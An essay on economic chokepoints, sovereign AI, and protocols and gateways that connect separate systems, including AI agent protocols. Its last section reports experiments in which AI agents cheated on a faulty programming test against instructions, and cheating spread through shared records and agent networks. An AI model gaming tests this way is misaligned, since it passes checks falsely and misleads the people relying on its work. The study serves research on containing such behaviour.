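SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative near Brussels that serves as a hub for payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that belonged to a New York bank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. In 1997 the European Commission found that it had a monopoly and made it widen access, which brought in still more users. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, a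 much larger dependence than the one its founders had tried to avoid.

SWIFT turned down a request for its records in 1992. After the 2001 attacks it gave in to subpoenas from the US Treasury, which it could hardly resist because it kept a complete copy of its data in Virginia. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it went on serving Iranian banks, and in March the EU banned it from serving those on the EU sanctions list. Iran then made readmission to SWIFT a priority in the talks over its nuclear programme, and the 2015 agreement granted it. The exclusion worked unusually well as coercion because the US and the EU, which both had power over SWIFT, acted together, wanted something specific and were willing to restore the link once they got it.

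In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT again, this time against European objections. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but that was not enough to protect it from American pressure, and it dropped the Iranian banks. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up their own payment channel, INSTEX, which completed a single transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

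After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western politicians discussed excluding its banks from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. Russia built a domestic messaging system in response. When Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to drop seven Russian banks, at first sparing those that handled most energy payments. The EU later added other banks, but the war continued.

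The 2014 sanctions also influenced China, which launched CIPS, a payment system for its currency, in 2015. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) reports that CIPS now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. Fishman, who studies sanctions at the Council on Foreign Relations, regards CIPS as an insurance policy that China could expand quickly in a crisis, but he doesn't think it seriously threatens the dollar. The dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the leading Western economies froze Russia's reserves. Farrell and Newman had warned that using a hub as a weapon would eventually drive others away from it. So far, the targets have prepared alternatives, but the hub is still heavily used.

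### Chips and the machines that make them

AI chips are an even clearer chokepoint than bank messages, since Nvidia alone has more than 85% of the market by Fishman's figure. The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated the first rules.

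American policy has since both tightened and loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, set up worldwide licensing for chips and added controls on the parameters of some advanced closed models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review when chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 are sold to China. In May, the bureau issued guidance (2026) reminding exporters that they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign branches.

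Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other people's data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, the bureau filed a rule aimed at this practice, and the rule took effect three days later. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipments.

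Under the US rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. This equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a large AI data centre. Sites that operate as a single data centre are counted together, and the rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

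The United States has leverage over a data centre in Malaysia because the chips inside it remain subject to US law after export. A US rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule on 17 November.

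The foreign direct product rule extends American law further up the supply chain, to goods made abroad with American technology. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* says this and similar rules have prevented the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling their advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers. The Dutch government has also withheld licences for ASML's most advanced machines since 2019. Europe therefore does not fully control its strongest chokepoint in AI, because the American government can block a sale that the Dutch government would have allowed.

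### China's minerals and models

China has copied the foreign product rule. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese version lets the commerce ministry decide when to apply it. China can apply the rule effectively to rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and missiles, because it refines about 90% of the world's supply.

In April 2025, China answered President Trump's tariffs with export controls on rare earths. Within weeks Ford temporarily closed a car factory for lack of rare-earth magnets, and Washington agreed to lower its tariffs if China suspended the controls. The two governments soon repeated the exchange. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklists to any company at least half owned by listed firms, and on 9 October China announced new controls, including a plan to restrict worldwide sales of products containing Chinese rare earths (Cui, *Facts and Analysis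 of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*). The United States then suspended its ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, sees 2025 as the year in which the United States began to learn what it is like to have its own methods used against it.

Such a cutoff would cost China far less than the United States. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30% of the supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. Even a tenth of that would far exceed China's lost export earnings.

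China has now drafted export controls on AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that China would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind agents used in defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Exporting designs for stacked AI chips would require a licence.

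The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists as exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared. Within a week, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

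The draft's exemptions favour access that can be withdrawn. The draft would put more downloads of Chinese models' parameters under supervision, but leave access over the internet free of it. A foreign company that has downloaded a model's parameters keeps them, while one that uses the model over the internet can lose access whenever Beijing or the developer decides to end it. AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

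American services raise the same worry. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in 2025. Europeans worry more about the cloud, where four American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) have over 70% of the world market. No American government has ordered these firms to stop serving a European state, but European governments are already paying for domestic alternatives and replacing American software in sensitive offices. The panopticon effect is a further concern, since a company that hosts a ministry's AI system may be able to see what the ministry asks it, and the company's home government may be able to demand the records.

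### The case for building everything at home

Supporters of "sovereign AI" in its fullest sense draw a simple conclusion from these cases:

1. Another government can cut the links that a region depends on.
2. Sooner or later, one probably will.
3. A region that is cut off will suffer badly.
4. Each region should therefore build its own full set of chips, cloud services and models.

Fewer links can be used for pressure than it seems. Fishman argues that a true chokepoint has to pass three tests. One country, or a group of close allies, must dominate the market. Buyers must be unable to find substitutes quickly. And closing the link must hurt the target far more than it hurts the country that closes it. Medical masks failed the substitutes test. The United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, but within a year American factories had quadrupled production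 of N95 masks. American tariffs usually fail the dominance test because the United States buys only 13% of the world's imports.

Advanced chips pass all three tests. Cloud services nearly pass, though customers can move to smaller providers if they have time. Models are furthest from passing, at least for ordinary uses, because open-weight models from several countries are only months behind the best closed ones. A region could therefore accept the argument about chips and still have little reason to train its own frontier model.

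The United States has already cut off China. A cutoff of American allies used to seem unlikely, but each American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the one before. In March 2026 President Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain for refusing to let the United States use its military bases. But he has tended to back down when markets fall, and the American cloud companies would lose a lot of money if Europe stopped trusting them. The chance that Washington will cut off a whole allied region in a given year is probably low, but the allies can no longer treat it as zero.

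A sudden cutoff can be ruinous. When the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts in 2018, the firm announced within weeks that its main operations had ceased, and it survived only because Xi Jinping asked Trump for a reprieve. But a region can prepare for a cutoff without replacing its foreign suppliers, so it doesn't necessarily need a full domestic set of everything. Suppose a cutoff would cost a region 200, standby arrangements costing 5 a year would prevent 150 of that loss, and a full domestic set costing 40 a year would prevent all of it.

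| Expected yearly cost if the chance of a cutoff is | 5% | 30% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No preparation** | 10 | 60 | 160 |
| **Standby arrangements** | 7.5 | 20 | 45 |
| **Full domestic set** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With these numbers, the full set is the cheapest choice only if the chance of a cutoff exceeds 70% a year. Real figures would change that threshold, but it would have to fall a long way before the full set became the cheapest choice for Europe or India. China has a much stronger reason to pay for the full set because it faces the conditions in the right-hand column for the most advanced chips.

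The full set may also be unavailable at any price. No region makes every part of an advanced AI chip, and a European chip factory would still fall under American rules if it used American tools. Duplication also leads to more duplication. Fishman describes research by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on what they call a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country that leaves a shared market makes it less valuable to those who remain, so more of them leave. "Buy American" policies under two presidents preceded similar "Buy European" proposals in February 2026.

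### Do controls slow a rival or teach it to do without?

Defenders of self-sufficiency often add that cutting off a rival backfires by forcing it to develop substitutes. Farrell and Newman report that the ZTE affair did lead Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. But eight years later, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still produces a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does. Export controls have probably both increased China's determination to make its own chips and reduced its output. Its models lag much less than its hardware, perhaps because developers can rent or smuggle chips and use the ones they have more efficiently. Nobody can observe how much China would have built without the controls, so estimates of their effect are partly guesswork.

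Whether the controls succeed also depends on their purpose. If Washington wants to weaken China, it should restrict chips before China can replace them. If it wants to deter an attack on Taiwan, Fishman points out, it should sell China more chips, so that the threat of cutting off sales would be stronger. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has pushed for tighter limits, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has talked of getting China "addicted" to American chips. By switching between the two approaches, Washington warns China and gives it time to prepare.

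A different objection to self-sufficiency is that mutual dependence keeps the peace. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued that entangled states are less likely to attack each other because they would damage themselves. Farrell and Newman replied that hubs make dependence too unequal to have this effect. Events in autumn 2025 partly support Nye, since two governments that could each do serious harm backed down within weeks. But the American suspension was due to last only a year, and the data-centre rule followed a week after the suspension was scheduled to end. The economist Adam Posen thinks China would win such contests because it can answer any American measure with a stronger one. Fishman disagrees because he thinks the dollar and advanced chips are harder to replace than rare earths. In his view, the American weakness is a low tolerance for economic pain.

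This kind of deterrence protects only regions with something to withhold. The EU has ASML, though Washington has influence over the company, and South Korea has memory chips. Most African and Southeast Asian countries can make no comparable threat, and they cannot afford the full set of AI inputs either.

### Links that are harder to abuse

Such countries have the most to gain from arrangements that make a cutoff less damaging. Buying from several suppliers protects against a government's cutoff only if the suppliers answer to different governments. A ministry that splits its work between Amazon and Microsoft is protected if one company fails, but an American order could still cut off both. A second source doesn't have to be large. Fishman recommends diversifying rare earths just enough to break China's monopoly, with other mines and refineries ready to expand. China has done roughly the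 same with CIPS, its cross-border payment system. The trade zone for critical minerals that the Trump administration has proposed to its allies would spread the cost among its members.

A government's cheapest backup for AI is an open-weight model that it has already downloaded, tested and adapted to its own systems. The model needs chips to run, but chips already installed keep working after an export ban, even if future chips report their location to the seller. Running a model for essential services also takes far less computing power than training one. The backup weakens over several years because the chips wear out and developers may stop publishing new models.

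Notice periods would make it easier to switch providers. If a hospital system needs 60 days to switch, a promise of 90 days' notice protects it well, while two weeks' notice barely helps. Governments that want to coerce will resist making such promises, because warning gives the target time to escape. They may still agree to give notice for civilian services, where a sudden cut would mainly harm patients and the supplier's reputation. Even a hostile measure can leave time to adjust, as the November rule did with its 90 days.

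A country can also pass laws that limit its own use of sanctions. American law already limits the president's power to block trade in food, medicine and informational materials. Fishman wants Congress to declare further sectors off limits without its approval, and to set similar limits on sanctions against treaty allies. Such limits would reassure a nervous customer more than another speech about restraint. Former officials and presidents of both parties have warned against overusing sanctions, but the number of sanctions has kept rising.

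Dividing a hub between jurisdictions gives more governments a say in how it is used. At the end of 2009, SWIFT moved the storage of its European messages from Virginia to Switzerland. The US Treasury could no longer obtain them by subpoena alone and had to negotiate an agreement with the EU, which took effect in 2010 with some privacy safeguards. The Iranian case showed that this protection fails if one government can threaten the hub's operators directly.

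Apertus, a public model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025, applies several of these ideas. Its makers published the parameters, the training code and an account of the data, so anyone can run or rebuild it. Public AI, a nonprofit project, offers it on computers that partners in several countries contribute, and can send a user's request to whichever is available. If one country withdrew, the others could keep running it. Apertus is much less capable than the frontier models and would be a poor replacement for them in difficult work, but it could keep a translation service or a public help desk going. Its makers trained it on Nvidia chips, so the next version still depends on an American export licence or exemption.

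## Technical protocols and gateways that join separate systems

In 1852, a telegram from Paris to the German state of Baden had to stop at a shared office in Strasbourg. A French clerk copied the text onto a form and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it into German and sent it on. A similar office stood at Oderberg, on the line between Berlin and Vienna. Prussia and Austria agreed that Austrian telegrams would have priority there on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates, according to *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a history from the International Telecommunication Union.

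The two clerks in Strasbourg acted as a gateway, which translates between two systems that stay different. The alternative is a standard, a specification that different makers or operators agree to follow. A protocol is a standard for exchanges that sets the form of each message, the order of messages, and the proper response to each.

Telegraph traffic soon became too heavy to copy by hand. In 1852, Belgium, France and Prussia agreed to let lines cross their borders without interruption. Two regional unions, one around Prussia and Austria and the other around France, wrote similar rules, and a few states, including the Netherlands, joined both. A single telegram could still fall under three slightly different conventions. In 1865, after two and a half months of talks, twenty states signed one convention. It covered equipment, operating instructions, tariffs and accounts, according to ITU's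 *1865 Paris*.

The convention covered only international messages and let each member run its domestic network as it wished. This rule, borrowed from the Prussian-Austrian union, made the convention easier for rival states to accept. The union had also put its lasting principles in a treaty and the technical details in separate regulations, so that a new type of equipment did not require a new treaty.

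### When a gateway can replace a common standard

The theory of gateways comes from a 1988 paper by the economists Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn, which appeared in French as *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (1991). They studied the American electricity industry between 1890 and 1910, when some companies supplied direct current and others alternating current. The rotary converter, a machine that turned alternating current into direct current on a large scale, let companies connect the two systems without scrapping either. A direct-current company could draw power from a distant alternating-current station and keep its existing customers and their motors.

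A gateway may still favour one side. David and Bunn connect the rotary converter with the spread of alternating current and the eventual disappearance of direct current. Once a company could add alternating current without abandoning its existing customers, it had little reason to keep building direct current plants. A region that accepts a gateway to a larger neighbour's system may likewise see its own system decline over the following years.

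A gateway can replace a common standard when translating costs less than switching and loses nothing that users need. Gateways work well for electricity because a converter wastes some energy as heat but delivers current as useful as any other. They worked for telegrams only while there were few of them, since each one took a clerk's time. Meaning is harder to convert than current, because if one system has a field for "do not pass this on" and the other has none, no translator can carry the instruction across.

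*Understanding Infrastructure*, a report on the history of large technical networks, adds that a gateway combines a technical device with a social choice, so few gateways are likely to work perfectly. The report distinguishes gateways improvised for one pair of systems, such as the rotary converter, from standard ones open to anyone, such as the shipping container. The container moves between lorries, trains and ships whose owners agree on little except its size and corner fittings. It works partly because the owners still decide what it carries and how they run their business.

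### How the internet joins independent networks

The internet consists of more than 75,000 networks that companies, universities and governments run independently. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which, despite its name, is a common standard. Suppose that network A, a Kenyan university, wants the world to be able to reach its computers:

1. A's routers announce to a neighbouring network, B, that A can deliver traffic for a certain block of addresses.
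2. B adds its own identifying number to the announcement and passes it to its neighbour C, which now has a path to A through B.
3. C may also hear of a path through D and E. Its owner's policy decides between them, usually on the basis of commercial terms first and length second.
4. C sends traffic for A to the next network on the chosen path. If that link fails, C switches to the other path.

BGP requires each network to follow one narrow set of rules but leaves it a good deal of autonomy. No step needs a central authority, neighbouring networks can use different equipment, and an owner can refuse any route or neighbour.

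BGP also depends heavily on trust, because anyone can claim to have a route to anyone else and the protocol cannot check. In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did this by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses, intended only for use inside the country, but its supplier in Hong Kong passed the announcement on. Routers prefer the route to the smaller block of addresses, and Pakistan Telecom's block was smaller than YouTube's own, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours.

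Network owners can now publish signed records of which network may announce each block of addresses, and by 2024 these covered more than half of the routes in the global table. Such a record would have exposed the Pakistani claim, but it does not cover the rest of the path, so it would not expose a network that falsely claims to be one step away from the true owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats BGP as a warning about lock-in, because it is as hard for a network to leave a common protocol on its own as it is for a bank to leave SWIFT.

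Domain names also need a shared starting point. When someone types example.org into a browser, a lookup program queries a root server to find the servers for .org, then queries one of those to find example.org, and eventually gets a numeric address. Twelve organisations run the root servers, and all publish the same list of top-level domains. If two regions used different lists, the same name could lead to a bank in one region and an impostor in the other.

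Until 2016, the US Department of Commerce had to approve every change to that list, which ICANN, a nonprofit organisation in California, managed under a government contract. Other governments had long disliked this, and they objected more loudly after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role, on the condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments then spent two years designing a system that lets them jointly remove ICANN's board. Four American states sued but failed to win an order blocking the transfer, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

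Ukraine's 2022 request that ICANN revoke Russia's .ru domain was a hard test of the new arrangement. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet running, not to impose sanctions. The transfer ended the US government's routine control over ICANN, but ICANN is still subject to American law.

Measurements suggest that routing and naming have stayed unified while access to content has become more divided. In *Reasoning about Internet Connectivity*, Baltra, Heidemann and colleagues (2024) define the internet's core as a set containing more than half of all active public addresses, in which every address can reach every other. Only one such majority can exist, and they found that no country or organisation could control it alone. They also found lasting pockets that only part of the internet could reach, some of them caused by commercial disputes.

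Filtering shows a different trend. For *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021), Hoang and colleagues tested 534 million domain names over nine months and found that China's censors falsified the lookup results for about 311,000 of them. That is less than 0.1%, but it includes some of the world's most heavily used services. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. The underlying protocols still work, so governments could undo most of this filtering and most of these shutdowns without any engineering.

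### Why WAPI failed abroad and 5G did not split

In 2003, China tried to make WAPI, its own security standard for wireless networks, compulsory. WAPI did the same job as the security built into Wi-Fi but was incompatible with it. The government kept the encryption method secret and required foreign manufacturers to obtain it through selected Chinese firms, some of them competitors. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China, the American government called the rule a trade barrier, and in April 2004 China postponed it indefinitely. Two years later, national members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) voted for the Wi-Fi method instead. Phones sold in China later supported both, but WAPI found almost no users abroad.

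Mobile telephony also began this period with competing standards. For the third generation (3G), Europe and Japan backed one standard, many American operators another, and China a third, called TD-SCDMA. The ITU accepted all of them as 3G, so a phone needed extra radio equipment to work everywhere. For 4G, most of the industry adopted LTE, a standard from 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies. LTE included China's preferred way of sharing radio frequencies as a variant. In 2016, while designing 5G, 3GPP's members argued over how to correct transmission errors. They settled on Huawei's preferred method for control signals and Qualcomm's for data.

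Timing explains part of the difference. WAPI arrived when millions of people already owned Wi-Fi equipment, whereas a new generation of mobile telephony requires everyone to get new equipment anyway. China also offered foreign firms nothing in return for adopting WAPI. In 3GPP, companies from each region got some of their patented technology into the common standard, and sharing the gains in this way made the battle of the sexes easier to settle.

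A country can share a technical standard with a rival without buying the rival's equipment. The United States bars Huawei from its 5G networks but uses the same 5G standard as China. However, its 2019 restrictions on Huawei left American engineers unsure whether they could legally discuss technology with the company's staff at standards meetings, until the Commerce Department issued a rule in June 2020 allowing it. A government that wants influence over a common standard has to let its engineers take part in meetings with the other side's engineers.

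### Protocols for AI agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects AI agents to tools and data. The agent's software gets a list of available actions and their required inputs from a server, then requests an action and receives the result. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) counts more than 1,000 community integrations and notes that MCP specifies what an agent can do but not how agents should deal with each other.

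Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, is a protocol that AI agents use to give each other tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its abilities and how other agents should authenticate. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and tracks its progress. A travel-booking agent might use A2A to send a booking to a hotel's agent, which would use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to check the hotel's database.

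Both protocols now belong to projects of the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts open-source software. Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) says that body exists to keep agents from splitting into incompatible company silos. A2A has absorbed IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol, as *AI Agent Communications in AI-Native 6G Network* (2026) reports. American companies have most of the influence in both projects, but anyone can read the specifications and build on them. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all added support for MCP in 2025.

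China has nonetheless begun its own family of protocols. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open project started by the developer Gaowei Chang in 2024, is designed to let agents with no prior contact find and authenticate each other on the open internet. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) contrasts ANP with A2A, which it describes as mainly for use inside organisations. ANP uses decentralised identifiers, a web standard that lets an agent prove control of its identity with a cryptographic key, without a central register.

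In June 2026, China's standards administration announced the GB/Z 185-2026 series, seven documents on connecting agents that cover identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that the series introduces a domestic protocol called AIP (Agent Interconnection Protocols). The state newspaper 科技日报 (2026) reported in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that a state electronics institute led the drafting with Huawei, Tsinghua University and more than 30 other organisations, and that 27 had won approval for trials by December 2025.

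Unlike WAPI, these documents are labelled GB/Z, which denotes guidance, so foreign companies do not have to comply. Beijing could still put pressure on them through government purchasing, and three Chinese agencies called in May 2026 for wider use of the agent standards. Officials argue that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs, according to Yicai's *智能体互联首套国家级标准体系发布* (2026). The complaint is fair at least on agent identity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) found that when one agent delegates work to another through A2A, the two still lack a cryptographically verifiable record of who is accountable.

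The standards bodies are moving more slowly than the companies. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC has produced general standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage AI, but no agent protocol in wide use. ITU study groups are working on agents in telecommunications networks. The American standards agency, NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre has a separate project on how agents prove their identity and permissions. Chinese researchers have submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains BGP. One is Sun and Zhang (2026), *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway*, an individual draft without formal standing.

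Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, argue for open standards from bodies of this kind and suggest that governments promote them through purchasing. They doubt that markets will produce interoperability on their own, because established companies gain from keeping their systems closed. The spread of MCP and A2A is some evidence against this view, though both are young and their owners have not yet had much to lose by sharing.

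Agents that use different protocols, such as A2A and ANP, need a bridge to communicate. *Co-TAP* (2025) describes a gateway with a two-way converter for each pair of protocols. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) proposes translating every protocol into one shared intermediate form and back. For six protocols, the first design needs 15 converters and the second needs 6. For twenty, they need 190 and 20. However, the intermediate form is itself a common standard, so regions that could not agree on a protocol would still have to agree on this form.

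Some software already bridges agent protocols. *InterSAGE* (2026) lists IBM's ContextForge, which relays both MCP and A2A traffic, and Microsoft's AgentMesh, which includes translators for both. But both protocols come from the same group of companies, and no public trial appears to have joined A2A to China's AIP. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) suggests a cheaper approach, in which language models do the translating. That would help with a product description, but a converter with fixed rules is safer for a spending limit because language models sometimes make mistakes.

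### An agent buys a service abroad

Suppose a Dutch furniture importer wants a shipment inspected before it leaves Shenzhen. The importer's agent uses A2A and is allowed to spend up to €500. A Chinese inspection company has an agent that uses AIP and charges 3,200 yuan, or €400 at 8 yuan to the euro. A gateway connects the two agents.

| | What the gateway can translate | What the parties must prove or agree |
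|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | The format of each agent's identifier | That the issuer of the identifier deserves trust |
| **Authority** | Spending limit, deadline, permitted tasks | That the importer really granted these powers |
| **Payment** | Currency and payment instructions | When the money moves, and who returns it if the job fails |
| **Data rules** | Labels on personal or restricted data | A legal basis for sending each item abroad |
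| **Logs** | Times and transaction numbers | That neither side has altered its record |
| **Liability** | The wording of the terms | Who pays for a mistake, and who decides |

The first obstacle is verifying identity. The gateway can turn a Chinese identity code into a form that the Dutch agent can read, but the code comes from an issuer unknown to the agent. The agent therefore needs evidence that the code belongs to a registered inspection company and has not been revoked. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes a separate identity layer that an agent would consult before opening an MCP or A2A session. *TessIndex* (2026) would map identities between registries and record where each came from. Either could carry the evidence, but the Dutch side would still have to decide whether to recognise the Chinese registry's certificates.

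The agent must also show that it is acting within its powers. The importer can sign a mandate that permits one inspection, for at most €500, by Friday, with no subcontracting. If AIP had no field for the ban on subcontracting, the gateway should stop the purchase and ask a person, because silently dropping the condition would give the Chinese agent more freedom than the importer allowed.

Losing a unit of measurement can do more damage. If the gateway dropped the currency, the Dutch agent would compare 3,200 with 500 and refuse a good offer. A Chinese buyer with a limit of 4,000 yuan, dealing with a European seller, could make the opposite mistake and agree to pay €4,000, eight times its limit.

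For payment, TessIndex describes a verify-then-pay process. The importer's bank could set aside the €400 and release it once the inspection report arrives and passes a check. The report may contain photographs of workers and drivers' names, which fall under Chinese rules on sending personal data abroad and, once they arrive, under European privacy law. The simplest solution is for the Chinese agent to leave out the names and blur the faces, since the importer only needs to know about the furniture.

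Both agents should log every offer, approval and payment under a shared transaction number. They can also exchange a digital fingerprint of each log entry, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the rest of the log. If the inspector examines the wrong container, the logs can show whether the Dutch agent, the gateway or the Chinese agent introduced the error. Because the logs can't show who should bear the loss, the companies need a contract that assigns it, names a court or arbitrator, and makes the gateway's operator responsible for faults in translation.

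Even with a good gateway, a purchase across systems is harder than one within a single system. If the gateway handled each of the six rows correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 6% of purchases would contain at least one mistake. People can tolerate that error rate for €400 inspections if refunds work well, but not for medicines. This is a reason to start with cheap, reversible services and to agree on common formats for the few fields that matter most.

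### The case against connecting

Connections between systems can spread failures as well as services. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Kurtz and Krawiecka estimate the losses at $5.4 billion to $10 billion. China escaped most of the disruption because few of its companies used CrowdStrike. Supporters of separate systems can fairly cite this in their favor.

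Another danger is that agents may copy bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the problem. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

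Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When lone agents read one sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

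Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, though nearly all of them saw it labelled as rejected. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

The experiment closest to a link between regions used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours over several rounds. Vaid planted one persistent cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents where links ran at random across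 the network and 26% where neighbours were mostly linked to each other. The experiment had too few networks to establish this difference, which would matter for cross-border links because they resemble the random ones.

These results need some care because all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Most experiments also used a single OpenAI model, so many of the agents were near-copies of each other. On another problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Using different models in different regions might therefore slow the spread of cheating. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so nobody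 can yet predict which models would resist.

Supporters of connecting the systems can reply that operators should filter what crosses. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that an agent cannot tailor its answer to them. A gateway could also hold back rejected work so that agents abroad never see it, although Vaid has not tested whether removing it stops the spread. Sending less history may help too. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

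In one experiment, warnings greatly reduced cheating by agents if they came early and in the team chat. When nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning in the chat and 2 after two. A note in the shared record had almost no effect. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Agent protocols should therefore give warnings their own channel, and gateways should deliver them before the work they concern.

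Limiting an agent's permissions does more to contain damage than to prevent impersonation. The Chinese inspection agent needs to read an order and return a report, but it doesn't need to install software on the importer's computers or see the importer's other suppliers. Without those rights, a fault or an attack will usually cause nothing worse than one bad report. However, someone has to approve each new kind of task, which makes agents less convenient.

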